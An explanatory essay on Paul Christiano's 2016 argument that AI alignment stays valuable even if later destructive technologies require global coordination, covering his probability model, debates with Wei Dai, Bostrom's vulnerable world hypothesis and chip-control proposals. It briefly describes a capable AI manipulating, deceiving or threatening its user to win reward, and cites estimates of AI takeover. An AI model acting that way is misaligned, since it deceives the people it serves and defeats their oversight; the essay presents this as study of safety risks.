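# Paul Christiano on aligned AI and cheap destructive technology

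## What question was Christiano answering?

In *Handling destructive technology*, Paul Christiano, an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), asked whether making AI safe is worth much if some later invention will let a small group of people destroy civilization anyway. He published the essay on his blog, AI Alignment, on 14 November 2016. His one-line summary was that solving "AI control" only delays the need for global coordination, "but it seems high-impact anyway." This account relies on that summary, Christiano's comments in online discussions, and passages that other people quoted from the essay.

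Christiano was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. That June he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. His November essay was about a danger that good design does not remove, because the person using the technology may intend the harm. Christiano later led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, announced his appointment to its board.

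### The terms

The meaning of "AI control" has changed since 2016. In *Scalable AI control*, a post from his blog that appears on Arbital, Christiano defined it as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as well as the systems are able to. More exactly, he described the problem as closing the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values. One of his examples is a learning system whose user presses a button to reward it for each finished task. This works while the system is weak. A much more capable system might plan a party that only looks good to the user, or might manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Christiano guessed that people would know how to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything impressive, but he defended early work on the problem as a hedge against being wrong.

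Researchers now usually call this problem alignment and use "AI control" to mean limiting the harm that a possibly misaligned system can do. The vocabulary was already unsettled in 2016, when Christiano ordered the three terms from broadest to most specific in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, published five days after the essay. In current terms, an aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want and does not pursue goals of its own against them. This definition doesn't restrict what those people want, so an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist would help the terrorist. Solving alignment therefore doesn't solve the problem of destructive technology.

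A destructive technology here means one that lets an individual or a small group cause mass destruction unless something stops them. Christiano wrote in one of the discussions that such technologies lead to bad outcomes unless strong coordination mechanisms prevent anyone from using them. Stopping everyone is a demanding standard, because a rule that 99 percent of people obey works well against burglary but is useless against a device that needs only one user. In 2023 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that for some technologies "destruction is easier than defense," and suggested guns, explosives and biological weapons as possible cases. The worry in the essay is about an invention that favors attack over defense as a gun does, but could harm all of civilization rather than only the people nearby.

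Coordination here means that many independent actors can agree on a rule and enforce it even on those who would rather break it. Christiano called the required level of coordination "getting our house in order", the point at which no one can use even the worst technology.

One form this could take is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The concept is broader than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that becomes self-enforcing once enough people follow it. A singleton can contain many different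 independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. All versions can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, which are costly even when no war follows.

Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. When a single state goes bad, its neighbors can overtake it or intervene and some of its people can leave, but a singleton has no outsiders to help and nowhere to escape to. He still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

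Christiano did not need to settle that forecast, because his essay addressed a conditional question. When he introduced it to forum readers, he said it was meant to show what AI control would still be good for if humanity will eventually have to form a singleton anyway. Readers who expect no such technology, or who expect protection to keep pace with it, have no reason to worry about the objection, and for them the case for alignment is simpler.

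### The dilemma

The objection is that alignment research makes no difference, whether or not humanity learns to control dangerous technology. If humanity learns to do this before anyone develops powerful AI, nobody will be able to build an unsafe AI, so it won't matter whether researchers had solved alignment in advance. If humanity never learns, some later technology will do what unaligned AI would have done, even if researchers solve alignment perfectly. In a phrase that readers quoted from the essay, solving the problem "merely delays the inevitable."

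Both conditionals are plausible, but "before AI" and "never" leave out "after AI."

| When the house gets in order | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before powerful AI | Civilization survives | Civilization survives, since nobody builds the unsafe AI |
| After powerful AI, before the next fatal technology | Civilization survives | Unaligned AI destroys it first |
| Never, or after the next fatal technology | The later technology destroys it | Unaligned AI destroys it first |

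The two columns end differently only in the middle row. If coordination comes late, but not too late, alignment determines whether anyone is still there to coordinate. The value of alignment therefore depends on how likely the middle row is, and Christiano later gave a rough probability model to estimate how likely it would have to be.

Two smaller points about the objection concern its wording. The first is about "in advance": a civilization that coordinates well might still want powerful AI some day and would then have to solve alignment, but it would have no deadline. The second is that "inevitable" describes only how things end. In the bottom row, an aligned AI still gives people the years between its arrival and the later disaster, and they would presumably value those years. The objection has force mainly for someone who, as Christiano did in this debate, measures success by how much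 of the long-run future goes well.

### His answer in outline

Christiano's answer has two parts. The first, given in the table, is that getting past AI safely gives humanity more time to prepare for the next danger but does not get humanity past it. The argument does not establish how much time. It could be short, and AI could make it shorter, since faster research can also lead to dangerous inventions sooner. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that AI was making many new harms possible, one after another.

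The second part is therefore important. During the interval, unlike in the years before it, people would have powerful AI working for them. In the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano wrote that powerful AI makes the necessary coordination significantly easier, and he called this one of the essay's main claims. Bostrom had made a related suggestion eleven years earlier, when he listed AI among the technologies that might help a singleton form, along with better surveillance, reliable lie detection and improved communication. He also noted that cryptography could make centralized control harder.

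Alignment matters to this second part as well. Christiano doubted that even a limited agency with exclusive access to advanced technology, which he called a "singleton-lite," could stay stable without significant progress on AI control. He did not explain why in that comment, but a plausible reason is that an agency relying on untrustworthy AI for monitoring and planning could find that AI competing with it for control.

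Christiano reasoned in the same way, but less abstractly, in the 2023 interview. He expected something like strong world government only in the very long run, after a long period of competing states. He thought AI could bring that world nearer by doing a lot of the intellectual work of figuring out how societies can handle conflict without war. He also wanted to "decouple" the social transition from the technological one, because AI development takes years, whereas people would naturally want to take generations to decide the future of their species. If AI were safe enough to use without first remaking world politics, people would not have to make those political decisions at the pace of AI development. This explains the purpose of the interval more fully than the 2016 comments do, but it came seven years later, so we can't assume he had it in mind when he wrote the essay.

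The essay's conclusion was also modest. It called alignment work "high-impact" without claiming that it was better than the alternatives. In a forum exchange about the argument, Christiano allowed that other approaches might be more promising. He suspected that alignment work was more effective, but said the comparison made little difference to his own choices because he was better placed to work on alignment. Someone with a talent for diplomacy could accept everything in the essay and still go into arms control.

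### Would an orderly house hold against a superhuman AI?

A reader in the discussion objected to the top row of the table, which assumes that a civilization that has its house in order is safe from AI whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The reader argued that institutions that reliably stop people from doing harm have only ever had to deal with beings of human ability, and may fail against something superhuman. The reader compared this to a family home in perfectly good order, which would not stay that way if Magneto, the comic-book villain who controls magnetic fields, moved in. If the objection is right, coordination before AI does not make alignment unnecessary, and the first half of the dilemma fails.

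The reply in the thread was that the objection has the institutions acting too late. If the house is totally in order, no one gets as far as building a powerful unsafe AI, so society would be safe even if switching on such a machine destroyed the world at once, with no chance to respond. According to the reply, people may some day discover other technologies that are just as simple and as final, and a house in order has to be robust against those too.

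As far as it goes, this reply is correct as a matter of definition.

In the reply, institutions have to restrain the people who might build a superhuman machine, rather than the machine itself. Those people have ordinary human abilities, and if none of them can build the machine, institutions never have to restrain it.

The drawback is that the standard becomes much stricter. A world with working controls on pathogens and uranium but none on AI does not meet it. Neither does a world that would act against a dangerous AI project only after the machine was running. A stricter standard makes it less likely that humanity gets its house in order before powerful AI arrives, so the top row of the table becomes less probable. That somewhat weakens the claim that alignment will prove unnecessary. It does not necessarily help Christiano, because in the middle row humanity has to meet the same standard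 before the next fatal technology arrives. Unless AI makes coordination easier, much of the probability lost from the top row may move to the bottom row.

The time left for the top row now looks short by Christiano's own estimate. In November 2026 he told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He argued that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would itself require coordination before AI, but far less than the 2016 standard of a house in order, because it would restrain only a handful of companies for a while rather than everyone permanently.

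## How much is alignment worth if another danger follows?

Alignment affects survival only if humanity learns to coordinate after powerful AI arrives and before the next fatal technology does. Christiano expressed this in symbols while debating Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, in the comments on a forum post by the researcher Jessica Taylor. The post was about Christiano's disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's researchers wanted to design AI from well-understood principles, while Christiano wanted ways to align whatever messy systems machine learning produced.

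Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side, partly because he expected hard philosophical problems to come up alongside advanced AI, some too urgent to leave for later. Christiano answered that even if Dai was right about this, it could not lower the value of alignment work by much more than a factor of two.

### The model

Christiano's model, which he called "very crude", uses only two probabilities. P1 is the chance that humanity coordinates before anyone develops AI that would be catastrophic without AI control, meaning alignment. P2 is the chance that humanity coordinates before the next destructive technology after that. P2 is at least as large as P1 because Christiano assumes that once humanity coordinates, it stays coordinated.

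If nobody solves alignment, civilization survives only if it coordinates before AI arrives, which has probability P1. If researchers solve alignment and no later technology is dangerous, survival is certain, so alignment adds 1 − P1 to the chance of survival. If a later technology is dangerous, the chance of survival rises only to P2, so alignment adds P2 − P1. Christiano measured these gains as a "fraction of the universe", roughly the share of the long-run future that goes well. He claimed that P2 − P1 is at least half of 1 − P1.

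Dividing the smaller gain by the larger one puts the claim in a simpler form:

q = (P2 − P1) / (1 − P1)

The numerator is the probability that humanity coordinates after AI but still in time. The denominator is the probability that it fails to coordinate before AI. So q is the probability that humanity coordinates in time, given that it failed to do so before AI. Christiano claims that q is at least 1/2.

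| P1 | q | P2 | Value of alignment, no later danger | Value of alignment, later danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With P1 at 0.2 and q at 0.5, the later danger halves the value of alignment, as Christiano said. With q at 0.1, it divides the value by ten. In the last row, a much higher P1 makes alignment worth less, but the later danger still halves that value because only q determines the proportion lost. Someone who thinks that later dangers make alignment nearly pointless therefore has to argue that q is close to zero, not just that such dangers exist.

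This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the later danger is certain to exist. Suppose instead there is an even chance that a technology of this kind is possible. With P1 at 0.2 and q at 0.1, alignment is worth the average of 0.8 and 0.08, which is 0.44. The possible later danger reduces alignment's value by a little less than half, even though q is far below Christiano's threshold.

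It also leaves out any effect of alignment research on when AI arrives. Wei Dai (2025) argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that this effect can be large. He called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. Solving such a problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders can't see. He concluded that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value.

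The same reasoning applies to coordination, which also takes time. Suppose that solving alignment makes AI arrive so much sooner that the chance of coordinating first drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Without alignment, the chance of survival is 0.2. With alignment and q at 0.5, it is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so alignment is still worth 0.35. With q at 0.1, it is 0.19, slightly lower than without alignment.

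That result depends on leaders holding back until researchers solve the problems they can see. A commenter on Wei Dai's post doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai also understood Christiano's counterargument to be that work on visible problems in current models can build the skills researchers need for the less visible ones.

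### Does one-half follow?

Wei Dai wrote that one-half "seems really high." He thought Christiano had argued in the essay only that AI could help coordination as much as it helps people create destructive technology, and he did not see how that supported a figure of one-half. Christiano did not reply to this point in the thread.

A simple example, which neither of them gave, shows why the step fails. Suppose that after AI arrives, coordination comes at a constant yearly rate c and a fatal technology at a constant yearly rate d, and that whichever comes first decides the outcome. The probability that coordination comes first is c/(c + d). If AI multiplies both rates by ten, the probability is 10c/(10c + 10d), which still equals c/(c + d).

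If the rate of coordination, c, is 1 percent a year and the rate of destruction, d, is 9 percent, humanity has a 0.1 probability of coordinating in time, and the average wait until one of the two happens is ten years. If AI makes everything ten times faster, the average wait falls to one year, but the probability is still 0.1. To raise it to one-half, AI would have to speed up coordination nine times as much as it speeds up destruction. Speeding up both equally gives one-half only if the two rates were already equal.

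Christiano offered one-half as a minimum, whereas ignorance about which event comes first might justify it only as a central estimate. That estimate would also ignore evidence, because q applies only to worlds that have already failed to coordinate before AI. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at coordinating. If it is good, it has a 40 percent chance of coordinating before AI and, failing that, a 90 percent chance afterwards. If it is bad, the chances are zero and 10 percent. Averaging 90 and 10 would give a q of 0.5, but failure before AI makes the bad case more likely, which lowers q to 0.4. The correction is small here, and it would be smaller still if AI arrived so soon that even a cooperative civilization had little time to coordinate first.

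Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI helping coordination more than destruction, or on coordination already having been the more likely of the two. His view that AI makes coordination significantly easier could support the argument, but only if AI helps coordination more than destruction by a large enough margin.

His later forecasts allow a rough check. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts estimates that he published in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent, made up as follows:

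- 15 percent that AI systems built by humans take over
- 7 percent that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later
- 9 percent that most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism
- 15 percent that people ruin things in some other way, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments

In 85 percent of cases, then, the AI that humans build doesn't take over, and in 54 of those 85 the decade ends without irreversible damage. That is about 64 percent, which is above one-half. It isn't the same as q, though, because a civilization can get through ten years without having its house in order. If the same risk continued for a second decade, the chance of getting through both would be about 40 percent. Christiano probably wouldn't expect the risk to stay constant, since he tied much of it to a period of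 rapid change. He also warned that the numbers were best guesses that varied from one day to the next. They are compatible with his claim from the earlier debate but give it little independent support.

### Philosophical errors as a later danger

The debate began with philosophy, and Christiano brought in destructive technology as a comparison. He reasoned that some philosophical errors might be just as disastrous, and that institutions that could stop anyone from using a doomsday device could also stop anyone from acting on a half-finished answer to a philosophical question. In the model, a fatal philosophical error is another possible next danger, so P2 covers it.

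Wei Dai gave bargaining between AIs as one example. He expected AIs with different goals to merge into coalitions, because merged systems waste less and can overpower the rest. An AI whose makers had not worked out how to merge on good terms might accept bad terms or lose the competition. Christiano thought simple rules would capture most of the gains from merging. For example, two AIs of equal influence could build a joint agent to secure resources for them and later flip a coin for control of everything.

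Wei Dai objected that the coin flip suits only a party for which twice the resources are twice as good. A party with logarithmic utility, which values every doubling equally, would lose far more by ending up with nothing than it could gain by winning. Christiano replied that the default was a gamble anyway, since a party that doesn't mind risk can keep placing bets until it has lost everything or can win a war. Wei Dai then described three parties that each own a third of the universe, two of which could join forces to destroy the third. Christiano said this raised his estimate of the losses only a little. He thought destructive technologies were a much larger problem than urgent philosophical questions.

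He also thought the disagreement changed the value of alignment by less than a factor of two. Both men already expected destructive technologies, so adding philosophical errors would only make the next danger arrive sooner. In the rate illustration, q is 1/2 if coordination and fatal technology arrive at equal rates. If fatal philosophical errors also arrive at that rate, q falls to 1/3, and alignment loses a third of its remaining value.

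Wei Dai objected to grouping destructive technology with philosophical errors. Dai argued that nearly every AI, aligned or not, has a reason to prevent a technology that would destroy everything, unless it wants destruction, so the AIs would only have to figure out how. But philosophical problems hold back aligned AIs in particular, because they have to wait for slow humans to decide how to merge or improve themselves safely. Unaligned AIs would have no reason to join an agreement to wait and could use the delay to get ahead. If so, coordination against philosophical errors would be harder to reach than coordination against weapons, and a single P2 would hide the difference. The objection assumes that aligned and unaligned AIs exist at the same time, a situation the model leaves out.

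Another commenter questioned whether unaligned AIs would have this advantage, because their values might also be complicated and slow to work out, which would delay them too.

The answer depends largely on whether people can postpone a hard question without ending up in a weaker position. Taylor proposed a test case in which an AI keeps a group of humans safe in a sealed box, gathers as much power as it can, and asks them a hundred years later what to do with it. Wei Dai thought the box would be an attractive target, and that attackers would need to succeed only once. Christiano replied that guarding it should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. Wei Dai disagreed because an AI, unlike people in a box, can copy itself, spread out and move away from an attack.

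Christiano returned to the issue in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. If this is true, delay puts aligned AIs at little disadvantage, because they can collect resources as fast as their rivals while people think about how to use those resources.

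Wei Dai answered that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which unaligned AIs would exploit. Christiano replied that the user's instruction could be as broad as acquiring influence to use later, and that the AI would draw on everything its rivals know to judge which resources are useful. This answers the worry about clumsy instructions, but it doesn't help people who refuse to compete in this way. Christiano himself worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

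### Alignment or coordination?

Christiano accepted that later dangers make it more valuable to improve society's general ability to handle them and to develop remedies for particular technologies, perhaps valuable enough to come before alignment. He also pointed out that the factor of two holds only when value is measured as a share of the universe. Measured in dollars, the value of alignment could fall further, because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

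Christiano did not do the same calculation for coordination work, but it can be done with his model. If a is the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, the chance of survival with a later danger is P1 + a × q × (1 − P1). Because a and q are multiplied, raising one does not improve the chance of survival if the other is zero. Suppose P1 is 0.2 and a is 0.5. If q is also 0.5, adding ten percentage points to either a or q raises the chance of survival by four points. If q is 0.1, adding ten points to q still raises it by four, but adding ten points to a raises it by only 0.8. In that case, alignment is the better choice only for someone whose effort would raise a by more than five times as much as it would raise q.

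This is why comparative advantage, Christiano's main personal reason for staying with alignment, matters more than it may seem to. A researcher trained in machine learning theory might well be five times better at alignment than at international politics. Christiano said that without this advantage he would have thought more about how promising coordination work was.

Christiano gave two more reasons for working on alignment to a commenter who wanted to tackle coordination directly. He said that alignment has a reasonable chance of succeeding even if AI developers fail to coordinate, and that alignment research can itself help people coordinate. If researchers try hard to align a kind of system and can show that it can't be done, they can make a strong case to the field for restricting it.

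Christiano saw how each reason could fail. A proof that alignment is impossible would end the hope of succeeding without coordination, though it might help bring coordination about. And if someone persuaded AI researchers to agree in advance to restrict AI should it prove dangerous, evidence from alignment research would be much less necessary. He thought a sufficiently persuasive and accomplished person could probably get such an agreement already. He told the commenter that he would really like to see more people working on coordination, and apologized if he had seemed dismissive of it in the past.

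## What would it take to contain such a technology?

When Christiano introduced the essay to forum readers, one doubted that anyone could keep dangerous AI from being built without using AI for very intrusive monitoring everywhere. Christiano replied that anyone who believes this should find his conclusion more convincing, since AI would then be extremely useful for coordination. But he disagreed with the premise, and to explain why, he compared containing a technology by controlling the machines with containing it by watching the people.

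### Controlling machines or watching people

As an example of controlling machines, Christiano asked readers to imagine a world like ours in which a singleton-lite has exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950. He compared its position to a modern state's effective monopoly on violence. Its control extends along the supply chain. It controls all the powerful computers, so nobody else can run an AI. It also controls the chip factories, so nobody else can build such computers, and it controls advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis, so nobody else can build a chip factory.

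Such an agency mostly has to guard buildings, but it also has to use force against anyone who tries to build a rival industry in secret. Christiano thought a secret project like that would need so many people that the agency could look only for groups of hundreds of criminals working together, as governments already do.

The alternative is to let people keep the technology and watch them closely enough to stop any misuse. Christiano thought that cheap human-level AI would certainly be enough to watch every living person, and that much less capable AI could probably do most of the monitoring.

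Christiano thought people would be "much better off" without powerful computers than with both the computers and surveillance tight enough to prevent harm. He didn't explain why at length, but one reason follows from his description. Controlling computers limits what people can own, while surveillance has to cover whatever they do with them. A computer training a dangerous AI may look much like one doing harmless work, so somebody has to check what it is running.

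The two approaches also need AI to different degrees. Guards and inspectors could control factories without AI, but watching billions of people without it would take an enormous police force. According to Christiano's main claim, AI would still make both approaches easier.

Two years later, Christiano (2018) wrote in *Surveil things, not people* that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources, freely used, is enough to destroy the world easily. He thought society would need to change significantly to cope with that. The title suggests that he still preferred to watch objects rather than people, but this danger is harder to contain than the one in his forum example because the attacker doesn't need hundreds of accomplices. An agency that looks only for large groups will miss the attack. It would have to track the materials and machines that the attack requires,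 even in small quantities.

### Objections to the singleton-lite

One forum reader called the singleton-lite a dystopian nightmare and preferred destruction by AI. Christiano asked how, in terms of liberty, it differed from state control of nuclear weapons. He also explained that the 1950 date was only an analogy. An agency might some day control all technology invented after, say, 2040, but nobody will take the world back to 1950. In the analogy, the agency forms in 1935, before anyone owns the technology it will control.

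Critics answered that people would still lose a great deal. Technology from after 1950 includes the internet and nearly all of modern medicine, and one critic said Christiano was arguing for enforced stagnation. An agency with exclusive access could still share the benefits. If it had been formed in 1935, it could have produced the polio vaccine, which arrived in 1955, and given it to everyone. But the public would have depended on the agency's goodwill, and outside scientists could not have developed the vaccine themselves. Another participant suggested a milder version, in which licensed companies and laboratories could use powerful computers if they showed they weren't building AI, much as regulated power plants can use nuclear fuel.

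Nuclear technology is also a precedent for whether such control works, and a critic pointed out that control had not stopped North Korea. Christiano conceded that the world has kept most actors from developing nuclear weapons, but not all. By his own standard of a house in order, that is a failure. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no other kind of group that had ever had one. Control of uranium and plutonium has so far kept the weapons from small groups, though it has failed to stop some governments. A singleton-lite would have no rival governments to stop, so the nuclear record gives more hope that such an agency could work once it existed than that one could be created by treaty.

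The critics' most difficult questions were how people could remove this agency and what could counterbalance it if it alone had advanced technology. Christiano had said that he didn't see why it would be a dictatorship any more than other governments are, since a democracy can make and enforce laws without becoming one. He didn't answer either question in the thread. A constitution could require the agency's leaders to stand for election, but this would be harder to enforce than it is for governments today. Leaders who ignore an election now risk resistance from their citizens and pressure from other countries, and an agency with a monopoly on powerful computers and modern factories would have much less to fear from either.

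Christiano also reminded his critics that he had said "we can imagine X," not "we should strive to create X." He had described the singleton-lite to show that containment doesn't require invasive surveillance, and for that purpose it only has to be possible. But if a later technology will destroy any civilization that can't contain it, people will some day have to choose among such arrangements, and it will matter a great deal whether they can remove the people in charge.

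### When anyone can get the materials

Bostrom's paper describes a case in which controlling machines would not be enough. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one. He called this scenario "easy nukes."

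Secrecy would probably fail. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. The remaining option is to control the materials, but no government could eliminate metal, pieces of glass would remain everywhere, and some people would hide their batteries. Even in the version Bostrom called optimistic, the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials and rely on paid informants and frequent home raids.

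When the dangerous things are household goods, a government can't monitor them without also monitoring their owners, so Christiano's distinction between the two no longer holds.

Bostrom used the scenario to introduce a general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. The exception is a civilization that has sufficiently left what he called the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

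- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

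Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Christiano's model measured how much of its long-run future a civilization loses, and one that lost 15 percent of its people and recovered might lose little of it.

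Bostrom regarded the hypothesis as an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities involve states with strong reasons to attack first, slow damage from many small actions, or accidents. The one closest to Christiano's worry is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive, and a less destructive one can qualify if it is easier to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom expected civilization to last only a few years.

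### Bostrom's remedies and their costs

Bostrom considered four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejected a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favored slowing especially dangerous lines of research. He also expected little from changing motives, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

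That figure looks surprisingly low because people know so little about how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Depending on the technology, it might take one or thousands. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten. Halving the residual group helps only if the number lies between the group's old and new sizes. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, or roughly 7.5 percent of the possibilities.

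Threatening punishment doesn't help much either, because these people are willing to accept it. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people.

He therefore concluded that a general ability to stabilize the world requires policing that can stop an attack before it happens. He illustrated this with the "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI interprets the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Christiano had suggested a similar division of labor. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. Global governance would also be necessary, because the fatal attack could begin in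 a single country that refused to police its citizens.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, and he listed serious drawbacks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A bad world government, like a bad singleton, might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He did not judge whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and he wrote little about them because he thought people already knew them well.

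The drawbacks would be easier to accept if governments could wait to build the system until a particular danger appeared. Bostrom doubted that they could, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while construction would take years. He considered building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but acknowledged that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism," a system that a later government could turn on.

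### How long do rare materials stay rare?

Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than their examples suggest. Bostrom called restricting access to materials and instruments a great way to reduce some threats, and he recommended starting with partial restrictions. For example, a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. He objected only that such measures fail when an attack uses ingredients that are already everywhere or that the economy needs in too many places. Christiano's standard covers even the worst technology, so the easy-nukes case is a problem for the singleton-lite too. Guarding laboratories would not be enough, because someone could have the key idea elsewhere, as Szilard did on a walk.

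Advanced AI itself currently depends on scarce, specialized chips for training. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released Plan A, which *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up as an arms control deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with their governments and accept inspections. Either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely.

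*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan by comparing it to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules burden manufacturers, pharmacies, doctors and patients, but they haven't required the government to watch everyone else. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model without specialized chips would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. Christiano made much the same argument about a rival industry.

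In 2016, a forum reader objected to Christiano that AI might not need an industry, only someone with the right software tools. For training the most advanced models, the objection has not held up so far. It is stronger once a model exists, because anyone can copy a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training did. Plan A would therefore ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which the blog post accepts as a real loss of freedom. Ordinary computers could also become a problem, so if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, options under the plan would include capping sales or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

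The plan also provides a counterbalance to the controlling agency, since two governments would share control. But one participant in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objected that each country would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, because either could easily cripple the other, though it would suffer the same in return.

### Is the danger growing, and could surveillance feed it?

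All these measures have drawbacks now, while the danger they address is hypothetical. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of lethality and found an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

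This is good evidence against the common belief that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because easy nukes would have arrived with a single discovery and no earlier trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a fire that might spread across the planet, since burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen had not done detailed calculations, but the example shows how a world can be safe for a long time and still have a fatal vulnerability.

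Hanson also worried that policies designed for extreme cases turn out badly, as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. He argued that we have to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government against unlikely catastrophes that more government could cause. He thought Bostrom should have looked for new dangers from more government and not just relied on the familiar ones.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a different reason for doubt. Few groups want to end the world, so those that do are probably less competent than malicious groups in general, and they matter only if they also have the knowledge and the means. This lowers the risk from technologies that are hard to use, but it does little to lower the risk from easy nukes, because almost everyone has the means to use them.

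Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He proposed that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. Surveillance introduced to stop them could slide into totalitarianism and create more of them. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses faith in humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

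The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't establish how large the effect is. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests that the effect might not matter much. If halving the residual lowers Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Surveillance that stopped most attacks could then still be worthwhile, and Ćirković's remedy of deradicalization would reduce the risk only slightly. But the arithmetic leaves out people inside the surveillance system, where one radicalized officer who can switch off the monitoring could be more dangerous than thousands of radicals outside it.

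Ćirković also wanted researchers to map possible technologies so that society could avoid the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. But such a map would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor gave an interview describing in general terms how someone could make a crude nuclear bomb, and that a physicist who read it then worked out the design. The difficulty of getting plutonium, rather than ignorance of the method, protected the public.

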